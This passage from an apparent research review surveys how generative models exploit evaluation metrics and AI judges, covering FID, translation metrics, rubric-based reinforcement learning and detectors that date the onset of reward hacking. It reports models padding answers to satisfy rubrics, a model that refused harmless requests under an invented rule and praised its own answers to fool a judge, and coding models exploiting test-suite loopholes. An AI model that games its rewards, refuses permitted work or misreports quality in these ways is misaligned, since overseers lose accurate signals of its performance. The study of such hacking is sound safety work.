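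ImageNet has no category for faces, and Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) found in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that FID for portraits depended heavily on objects around the face, such as seat belts and bow ties. They generated 250,000 portraits and weighted them to minimize FID. They then sampled 50,000 portraits according to these weights, without altering any of the images.

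The portraits showed no clear improvement even though FID fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78, a drop large enough that the difference should have been obvious. Portraits with the largest and smallest weights had visible artifacts in roughly equal proportions. When the distance was recalculated with features from other networks, it fell by 37% with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, and by only 4% with CLIP, which was trained to match images to captions.

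A developer using ResNet-50 as the held-out check would thus have seen more than half of the percentage improvement confirmed. In another comparison, where the images did visibly improve, the CLIP distance fell by about 40%, so its small change here was not simply due to a lack of sensitivity.

The same problem can occur without anyone trying to manipulate FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared two portrait generators with similar FIDs, one of which was trained using an ImageNet classifier. That generator produced more distorted faces, and the CLIP distance correctly ranked it as the worse of the two.

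### Training directly on Fréchet distances

For years, FID was mainly an evaluation metric, because a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images and a training step usually has at most about a thousand. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by keeping running averages of the features from earlier steps and calculating the gradient only from the current images. They could then fine-tune a generator directly on the Fréchet distance, with any network supplying the features.

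The table shows results for one small generator. Each number is the distance between generated images and the ImageNet training set, divided by the same distance for real images outside that set. A value of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as those real images are, and lower is better.

| Features used in training | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP |
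|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 |

Training on Inception features lowered FID from 3.31 to 0.81, well below the 1.68 of new real photographs. The generated images were still distinguishable from photographs, so the score overstated their quality. However, all five held-out distances also improved, and Yang, Geng and colleagues judged the images better than the original model's, so quality was not falling.

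Training on SigLIP, a network that, like CLIP, learned from images and text, raised FID from 3.31 to 7.71. The CLIP distance fell by more than half, and the images had better object structure than those from the model with the lowest FID. If that visual judgement is right, the rise in FID was a false alarm. The held-out distances split by architecture. They got worse for both convolutional networks, Inception and ConvNeXt, and improved for all three networks that, like SigLIP, are transformers.

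A formal human evaluation covered only models trained on the mixture of SigLIP, Inception and MAE features. Seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes. They preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals in all three generator families tested, but still preferred real photographs to the best model. The result confirms the improvement for the mixture, but doesn't show whether FID was wrong about the model trained on SigLIP alone.

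When the optimization became more extreme, disagreement between metrics correctly indicated that the images had got worse. In a stress test, Yang, Geng and colleagues increased the learning rate a hundredfold and optimized two Inception-based scores. FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the average ratio across the six sets of features rose from 13.70 to 50.66, and the images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours.

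In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal during a training run on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception distance fell by 29.4% while the held-out CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. In a separate experiment, they left the generator unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The pattern was plainly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. The training run shows that a held-out distance can start rising while the optimized distance keeps falling, but without human ratings from the same steps, it can't show whether the rise came before the images got worse.

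To make exploitation harder, Gao, Zhou and colleagues added a feature network that keeps learning to separate real images from generated ones. For one generator trained on the SigLIP, Inception and MAE mixture, this lowered the average ratio across three held-out feature sets from 8.45 to 6.03. With the added network frozen, the average was 8.71, so the benefit came from updating the network during training.

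Other researchers have applied the approach to medical images (*Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, 2026) and extended it to models that generate images token by token (*Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*, 2026).

### Choosing translations with a metric

In machine translation, developers can optimize a metric without retraining the model. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding draws N candidate translations of a sentence, y₁ to y_N, and compares each with the others. It returns the candidate with the highest average score,

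(1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ),

where u is a metric that normally compares a translation with one written by a person. Here the other candidates take the place of the human translation. Suppose there are three candidates, and the metric gives 0.8 to the first and second, 0.7 to the second and third, and 0.5 to the first and third. The second candidate wins, with an average of 0.75 against the others.

MBR decoding is a form of best-of-n selection, so a larger n puts more optimization pressure on the metric. Even with an accurate metric, MBR decoding can choose a mistranslation that most candidates share, because a candidate with that mistake will agree with the others.

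BLEU, the oldest metric in common use, counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. A good translation that uses different words from the reference can therefore score poorly. Neural metrics such as BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are trained on human ratings of translations, so they can give a good paraphrase a high score.

*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) compared minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with beam search, the usual method, which looks for a translation with high model probability. With BLEURT as the metric for MBR decoding, BLEU fell but human ratings rose significantly. The translations chosen by MBR decoding were less probable and shared fewer word sequences with the references.

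This is a clear false alarm. The optimized metric rose and BLEU, a widely used held-out metric, fell, but human raters judged the translations to be better. The drop in BLEU reflected a real change in wording, but that change was an improvement. The human ratings make this a stronger example than the rise in FID under SigLIP training.

### When related metrics rise together

Human ratings have also exposed the opposite error. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared neural metrics with human ratings of translations chosen by MBR decoding and similar methods. The metric used for selection overestimated the translations' quality, as the optimizer's curse would predict, but so did other neural metrics not used for selection.

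Evaluating with a different neural metric is therefore not enough to remove the bias. These metrics often learn from the same collections of human ratings, which probably gives them some of the same errors. People rated translations selected with an ensemble of metrics higher than those selected with a single metric. That supports using ensembles for selection, but it doesn't make a related metric reliable for evaluating the selected translations.

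Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the problem "metric interference" in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. It arises when developers use the same metric, or related ones, both to tune a system and to evaluate it. The researchers studied using metrics to filter training data and to choose translations. Interference strongly distorted the scores of individual translations, even scores from metrics that nobody had optimized directly. Developers can cause interference before decoding begins, for example by discarding training sentences with low scores.

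Their correction, MintAdjust, is meant to make translation evaluation more reliable when there is interference. On the test set of a 2024 translation competition, it ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs.

The image results fit the same pattern, though with weaker evidence of what people would have preferred. PickScore and ImageReward rose with HPSv2 while images became over-saturated, and the ResNet-50 distance also showed much of an FID gain that nobody could clearly see. Scores from two held-out speech predictors also rose with a related reward. In each case, agreement between metrics from the same family would have made developers too confident.

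Using a metric from another family reduces that risk but makes false alarms more likely. BLEU fell when translations improved, and FID rose when training on SigLIP appeared to improve images. Family is also only a rough guide to whether metrics will agree. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, PickScore didn't consistently rise with HPS, although both are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences.

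Before relying on a held-out metric, a developer can test whether it gives better scores to outputs that people have already judged better. The CLIP distance improved when portraits looked better and barely changed when only FID improved. BLEU would fail this test for translations that improve by departing from the usual wording. The human ratings need to cover the kind of change the optimizer is likely to make, since a metric can correctly give sharper images better scores and still give a high score to an image of a person with three arms.

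## Language-model training runs graded by a second judge

Developers of language models can have a second judge grade the same outputs at regular intervals during training. This gives curves of the scores over time, which most of the speech and image experiments lacked. Many of these training runs use rubrics, so developers can check a judge's errors one criterion at a time.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

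In rubric-based reinforcement learning, every prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, and the judge, also called the verifier, marks each one as met or not met. If wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 when the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise, a common form of the reward is

R = [Σ wₖgₖ + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|.

The first sum covers desirable features, which have positive weights. The second covers faults, which have negative weights and earn credit when they are absent.

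Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advice to call an ambulance, 3 for a list of warning signs and 2 for questions to ask a doctor. A response that omits the ambulance advice but meets the other two criteria scores 0.5, the same as a response that only says to call an ambulance. Such a score can overstate quality because the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet or because the rubric rewards the wrong things. A second judge that uses the same rubric can detect only the first problem.

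### A weak verifier and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In each domain, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

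Every 25 training steps, they calculated an exploitation rate on 300 test prompts:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums run over all criteria and prompts. N is 1 if the training verifier credits a criterion that it did not credit 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject that criterion. The rate is the weighted share of new credits that the whole panel considers wrong. This is a conservative estimate, because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if any panel member accepts it.

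| Training verifier | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points under the weak medical verifier. When both verifiers were compared with human experts' labels on a separate set of responses, the weak one scored only 4 to 6 points lower than the strong one on macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. The difference between the verifiers was therefore modest on fixed responses but became large once a model trained against them.

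The exploitation rate could have risen because there were more false credits or because there were fewer sound ones. Suppose that 100 new credits include 39 false ones. If the number of sound credits later drops from 61 to 21 while the number of false ones stays the same, the rate rises from 39% to 65% without any additional exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues report that training also produced more false credits, so a drop in sound credits can't be the whole explanation, but the rate would still tend to rise as genuine improvements ran out.

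A high exploitation rate also doesn't mean that quality is falling. For the medical runs, they checked responses on HealthBench, using its physician-written rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Step | Panel score, weak verifier | HealthBench, weak verifier | HealthBench, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
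| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The two runs' HealthBench scores were almost identical at step 50 and only a point apart at step 200, although the weak verifier's exploitation rate was about twice the strong one's from the start. The weak run's score then fell, and by step 450 it had lost about a fifth of its HealthBench gain according to the checkpoint scores, or 25% according to the paper's text. In science, the panel score under the weak verifier levelled off and dropped by only half a point.

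The two verifiers also made similar kinds of mistakes. About a third of false credits went to responses that met only part of a criterion, another third to content that a response only implied, and the rest to content on roughly the right topic that didn't match the criterion. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and those proportions stayed stable throughout training. Tracking the types of error would therefore not have given a warning.

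Each configuration ran only once. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that several central results in the field rest on a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. The contrast between the verifiers is more convincing than the exact steps at which the scores peaked, because it appeared in both domains.

### Judges with the rubric and judges without it

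By all of these measures, the medical run with the strong verifier looked healthy. Its exploitation rate did not rise, the panel's score closely followed the verifier's, and its HealthBench score improved until near the end. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare the final model's responses with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without the rubric.

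The same three models gave opposite answers, so the disagreement came from the rubric and not from differences between the judges. Without it, they rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
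| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over the run, responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims. These trends are consistent with the model having learned to add material, but they don't prove it.

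If the rubric-free ratings are right, comparing the strong verifier with the panel clearly failed to reveal a decline in quality. The two agreed because they used the same rubric, so they shared its omissions. A better verifier reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In the ratings of GPT-5.4, one of the panel members, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak medical verifier and 0.95 with the strong one.

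The rubric-free judges, however, were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. These instructions would count against the trained model's style. The preference was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. No physicians compared the responses.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides an independent test. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians, such as whether a response clearly states that the user needs emergency care. The same judge scored both sets, so the conflict again came from the criteria. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied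 with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case.

Two judges also compared the responses without a rubric. Both preferred the original model in medicine (in 66% and 94% of comparisons) and the trained model in writing. In science, one judge preferred the original model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. Removing the rubric therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable evaluation, and a developer using only one of these judges would not have seen this disagreement.

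The paper also shows that a developer can find some of the reward's weaknesses before training. Researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same change as a harmless paraphrase caused. This test gives the earliest warning because it needs no training run, but it can only reveal weaknesses that someone thinks to test for.

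### A signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample ten responses to each question, and measure how probable the same model finds those responses with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C)]

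Here x is the question, C is the rubric, y is a response sampled with the rubric in the prompt, and the logarithms are averaged per token. The gap Δ is normally negative, and its size estimates the KL divergence between the model's response distributions with and without the rubric. As Δ approaches zero, the model's ordinary answers become more like those it gives when the rubric is in the prompt.

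Those answers are a difficult target. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained medical model had a panel score of 0.75, about twice the best score any checkpoint in the weak-verifier run reached without the rubric.

In each of the four runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. In the weak medical setting, the two peaks coincided at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter model. For the largest of the three models, Δ peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Stopping at the peak of Δ would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training verifier's score.

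The high correlations are weak evidence because both curves rise and then level off. The matching peaks are better evidence, and they make Δ a good way to choose a checkpoint after training. However, a peak in Δ is no more an early warning than a peak in the gold score.

Δ also misses whatever the rubric omits. Under the strong medical verifier, Δ and the panel's score both kept improving to the end of the run, although the rubric-free judges preferred the original model. Δ can show when a model stops learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not whether those criteria are the right ones.

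### Can a fixed bias bend the curves apart?

In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments of Yang and colleagues, the training judge was GPT-4o-mini and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both graded answers to questions outside the training data. In the medical run, the gold score peaked near step 240 while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, and the gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. The argument for calling this exploitation is that a fixed bias could not make the gap grow.

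The argument holds for more than a constant offset. Suppose a judge wrongly credits a fraction f of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a fraction m of met ones. If the true share of met criteria is q, the judge's score is

f + (1 − f − m)q.

As long as f + m is below 1, this score rises whenever q rises. The scores from two judges with fixed error rates must therefore move in the same direction. If one score rises while the other falls, at least one judge's error rates have changed.

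A widening gap is weaker evidence than curves that move in opposite directions. Suppose the training judge's only error is to credit 30% of unmet criteria, and the gold judge's only error is to reject half of the met ones. If q, the share of criteria met, rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the training judge's score rises from 58% to 72% and the gold score from 20% to 30%. The gap grows by four points even though quality has improved and neither judge has changed. Yang and colleagues avoid interpreting the size of the gap for a similar reason, and its growth needs the same caution.

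They concede an exception for a gold judge whose errors change with the model's outputs, which can happen without any change in the judge. Suppose half of the criteria concern clinical content and half concern communication, and the gold judge recognizes all the clinical criteria that a response meets but only 30% of the communication criteria. If training raises the true share of communication criteria met by 20 percentage points and lowers the clinical share by 10, the overall share rises by 5 points, but the gold score falls by 2. The judge's error rate for each kind of criterion stays the same, but communication criteria, which it often misses, now make up more of the criteria met.

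This explanation is unlikely to account for the whole decline. By step 600, the training judge gave credit where the gold judge did not on about 42% of the medical criteria, while the reverse happened on only 2.5%. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science response hit the length limit. The decline from the peak was about 22 points in science but only about 3 in medicine, and part of the medical decline may be an optimizer's curse, because the peak is the highest of some 30 noisy evaluations.

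The method that gives the paper its name leaves a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, so that no single criterion is a constant target. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs, dropping about half the criteria raised the late gold score from 50.4% to 57.4% and reduced the gap from 37.2 to 29.5 points, but had little effect on the peak. In the corresponding medical runs, the gold judge's pass rate at step 600 rose from 31.3% to 44.0% for context-awareness but barely changed for communication. The gains measured by the gold judge were therefore mostly in the content of the answers rather than their presentation.

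### The size of the gap and the time it opened

Yang and colleagues also trained smaller models, which makes it possible to compare the gap with the loss of quality across six runs without dropout. The late gold score and gap are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Run | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Loss | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 31.2 | 28.2 | 3.0 | 40.3 |
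| Medicine, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 4.7 | 46.9 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 3.5 | 50.0 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 17.1 | 37.2 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 21.6 | 46.6 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 15.9 | 48.1 |

The run with the smallest gap lost almost six times as much as the medical run with the same model size. An alarm threshold chosen on one domain would have been of little use in the other.

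For an early warning, it matters more when the gap widens. The rise from 29 to 44 points covers the whole medical run, so it doesn't show how much of the widening came before step 240. But a training score of 72% and a gap of 44 points imply a final gold score of about 28%, so the fall in the gold score accounts for only about 3 of the 15 points. An alarm based on the gap would have responded mainly to the rising training score.

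The weak-verifier medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues gives clearer evidence that the gap opens early. In the first 25-step window, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the new credits, while HealthBench did not peak until step 200. The model was still improving after this early warning, and a developer who stopped at step 50 would have given up about 60% of the eventual gain, as measured by either the panel or HealthBench.

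Some runs have no such healthy period. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. As the 2-billion-parameter model's reward rose, its ratings from a larger model fell steadily to about 1 point below the starting model's on a 10-point scale. The disagreement began at the same time as the decline, so it gave no early warning.

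They also calculated a newly rewarded failure rate, which is similar to the exploitation rate. It measures how often the larger model finds reward hacking among outputs that earn more reward than the starting model's output for the same question. They recommend treating it as a warning when it exceeds the rate of reward hacking among all outputs. For models with 2 and 32 billion parameters, it exceeded that rate even under a better reward that also checked the answers, although both models' average ratings improved. The rate correctly identified new failures, but it would have been wrong to take it as a sign that average quality was falling.

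### Computer-use agents checked by rules

When an agent operates a computer, a program can often check the result. CUAJudge was the judge in the desktop-agent run where the judge's pass rate rose much faster than the rule-based pass rate. Wan and colleagues also trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with two other judges, OS-Themis and their own SeekJudge, and with the rules themselves as the reward. They also used rules to measure test success, which they averaged over tasks not used in training.

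| Reward | Rise in reward's pass rate | Rise in rule-based pass rate | Unconfirmed rise | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 31.6% |
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 30.2% |

CUAJudge and OS-Themis had very different unconfirmed rises but almost the same test success, and their rule-based pass rates had improved by the same amount. In this comparison, the change in the held-out score predicted test success better than the gap did. The gap correctly indicated that CUAJudge's scores were inflated, but the policy trained on those scores was no worse than the one trained on OS-Themis's.

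SeekJudge's small gap is partly due to how it was calibrated. Before training, Wan and colleagues calibrated its scores on about a thousand attempts labelled by the same rules they later used as the check. When they removed this calibration in one setting, SeekJudge still led to higher test success than the rules did, so the calibration doesn't explain all of its success.

The rules also become a proxy when they are used as the reward. Training on them gave the highest success on the training tasks but not on new ones. The gap between the reward and the check was zero because the rules served as both.

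The rise in rule-based scores on training tasks could also hide a decline elsewhere. Averaged over two models and three types of application, test success under CUAJudge and OS-Themis ended below its level at step 15. A held-out judge or rule that grades only the training tasks could miss this loss.

### When the gold judge is fooled too

All of these comparisons assume that the second judge is harder to exploit than the first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where that assumption failed. The gold judge, a large model called GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, then used those judges to train language models.

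Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning. Most of the models trained with the immediate judges eventually earned the maximum score from the training judge, while their gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, the training score and the gold score rose together, but this was misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the trained models and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, invented a rule that supposedly forbade them, and added text endorsing its own response. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores, even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn specifically against the strategy.

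The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with GPT-4.1 as its judge, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, above several much stronger models. The benchmark used different prompts from those in training and compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. The model scored only 39.1% on the section of hard prompts, so the exploit transferred less well there.

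The likely reason is that the reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that written reasoning, the gold score fell again, as it had with the immediate judges. Agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses did not predict this difference. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had an agreement score of 85.9, slightly below the 87.8 of a 14-billion-parameter immediate judge, yet only the reasoning judge led to outputs that the gold judge overrated. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning probably gave the smaller judge some of the same weaknesses, so an exploit of one also worked on the other.

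This is a more serious miss than the rubric-free result, because reading the outputs leaves little doubt that they were bad. Gupta and Joshi list protection against such hacking of the gold judge as an open problem. One clue in the score curves was that the gold score rose slowly until around steps 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. This was only a reason to look closer, because a real advance can also cause a sudden acceleration. Counting how often the model refused ordinary requests would have been a more specific check.

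## Tests of early-warning detectors against known onsets

To show that a signal gives early warning of exploitation, researchers need to know when the exploitation began. They seldom know this for an ordinary training run, because exploitation can start in a few outputs long before anyone notices it. A judge used to find the starting point can also be fooled, as the gold judge that overrated refusals was. Researchers therefore test early-warning detectors on runs in which they planted the weakness or already knew how to recognize its exploitation.

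### Lead time, false alarms and misses

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, framed early warning as a detection problem. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, covering traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. True reward fell under five of the nine, and under four of those it fell abruptly once the agent's network passed a certain size. In the epidemic simulation, the reward left out the political cost of restrictions, and larger networks learned to impose strict rules before the public could see signs of infection. A trend fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted the drop.

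In the detection task from Pan and colleagues, a detector is given a trusted policy with moderate performance and must decide whether a second policy is aberrant. This requires a policy that someone already trusts, but no second quality metric. The detector classifies policies one at a time, so the task doesn't measure how early it could warn of a decline during training.

In a training run with a known onset, researchers can measure a detector's lead time as the number of steps from its alarm to the onset, which is negative if the alarm is late. They have to report lead time together with misses and false alarms, because a detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead and never misses an onset.

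### A judge with a planted bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment that makes the onset visible. A clean judge scores each response against a rubric. A biased judge looks for one planted feature and returns b = 1 if the response has it and b = 0 if not. The model's reward is

clean score + 0.5b.

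The researchers used four features: particular words, a warm tone with blessing phrases, praise for the response itself, and a fixed format such as three labelled sections. They planted each one separately in VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and in HealthBench, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model in each of the eight settings. In six, the model learned to produce the feature, and the reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The model did not exploit tone on VerInstruct or format on HealthBench, possibly because those features are rare in responses to those tasks.

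To date the onset, the researchers combined two measurements:

- The reward gap is the average reward minus the average clean score.
- Shortcut prevalence is the percentage of high-reward responses in which a text-matching rule finds the planted feature.

A candidate onset was the first step at which both the gap and prevalence, each averaged over five neighbouring steps, passed their thresholds. Combining three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four prevalence thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%) gave 12 candidates per run. The most frequent candidate became the reference onset, and the range of candidates shows how gradual the transition was.

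The reference onsets ran from step 68 to step 478. Much of this variation seems to depend on whether good answers already contained the feature. The researchers took responses from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and divided the odds that a successful response had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. This ratio was 1.02 in the run with the earliest onset and 0.53 in the run with the latest, and within each dataset, runs with lower ratios had later onsets. When training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces features that often accompany them. The ratio could therefore help forecast when exploitation will start, but a developer can calculate it only for a bias they already suspect.

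The time available to act after the onset also varied. In five of the six runs, shortcut use rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. In the run with the planted format, which was hard for the small model to produce, prevalence took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. A 50-step delay in the alarm would therefore have mattered much less in that run than in the others.

### What the reference onset measures

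The reward differs from the clean score only by the bonus, so the reward gap is half the share of responses that earn the bonus. The three gap thresholds correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of responses. Both parts of the onset rule therefore measure how common the shortcut is, not whether quality has stopped improving.

On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The model that exploited planted words ended at 44.4 and the one that exploited planted tone at 43.2, both below the cleanly trained model but slightly above the untrained one. The self-praising model fell to 36.1. On an instruction-following benchmark, all three exploiting models scored between 23.7 and 27.3, below the untrained model's 31.7. The CHERRL onset therefore marks when exploitation began, and an alarm that matches it may still be wrong if it is read as a warning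 that quality has dropped below its starting level.

The rule also favours detectors based on the gap. Every candidate onset requires a smoothed gap of at least 0.08, so an alarm that goes off when the same smoothed gap reaches 0.08 could never be later than the reference onset. A good lead time for that alarm would partly result from how the test defines onset.

CHERRL's test is also limited because its clean judge is an unusually good held-out metric. The clean judge is the reward without the planted error, so the gap between the two reflects only that error. A developer would have to know the flaw in advance to build such a metric. The gap still can't reveal the clean judge's own errors, because the reward shares them.

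### Finding the onset in a training log

The same researchers used CHERRL to test detectors that have no access to the clean score. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) is a language-model agent that receives the prompts, responses, rewards and rubrics from a training log. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut, counts how often it appears and searches for the training step where it began to spread.

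The comparison included a simpler monitor, a language model that read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the reasoning behind them. The table shows the estimates from the better of two RHDA versions and from this monitor:

| Run | Reference onset | Range of candidates | RHDA | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | no alert |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | no alert |
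| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | no alert |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |

RHDA's onset estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the VerInstruct format run, where its estimate still fell within the range of candidates. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. The fixed monitor missed half of the runs, and giving it access to the rewards did not help. Its estimates were also unstable, typically varying by about 160 steps when the researchers repeated the test on four of the runs, compared with 8 for RHDA.

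A second version of RHDA came within one step of the onset of self-praise on HealthBench but wrongly described the shortcut as a format template. One coding agent dated the same onset to step 158, about 300 steps too early, because responses were getting longer. Responses often get longer in healthy training too, so relying on length could cause many false alarms in live use.

These results measure how accurately a detector can date the onset of exploitation in hindsight. RHDA had the entire log, including what the model wrote after the shortcut became dominant, so its estimate of step 86 for an onset at step 91 does not show that it could have warned five steps early. When the researchers allowed it only a few tool calls, its estimates in some runs moved to the end of the log, where the shortcut was easiest to recognize. Testing lead time would require giving the agent only the log up to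 the current step and repeating this as training continued.

The evaluation also used only the six exploited runs, so it gives no false-alarm rate. An alarm that always went off at step 1 would have had an average lead of 251 steps on them. CHERRL does include four healthy runs, namely the two in which no exploitation emerged and one clean run per dataset, but four are too few. If an alarm stays silent in n healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as

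1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. That is 53% for four runs, and bringing it below 5% would take 59.

### Probing what the model knows about its tests

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* provides the best evidence of advance warning, using a signal from the model being trained. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite with three known loopholes, one of which let the model return an object that compares as equal to anything. The gold score came from a complete suite.

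At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of problems with candidate solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole, if any, it used. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The combined probe score is the share of known exploits for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

This is the score that rose 40 steps before hacking became frequent, near step 164. But the gold pass rate had already peaked at 0.49 near step 100, on its way down to 0.12. Solutions that passed the proxy tests and only some of the gold tests had become more common before outright hacks took over. The lead therefore depends heavily on which onset matters:

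| Signal | Step at which it crossed its threshold | Lead over frequent hacking | Lead over the gold peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges correctness | 27 | 137 | 73 |
| Predicts the tests' verdict | 47 | 117 | 53 |
| Identifies the loophole | 103 | 61 | −3 |
| Combined score | 124 | 40 | −24 |

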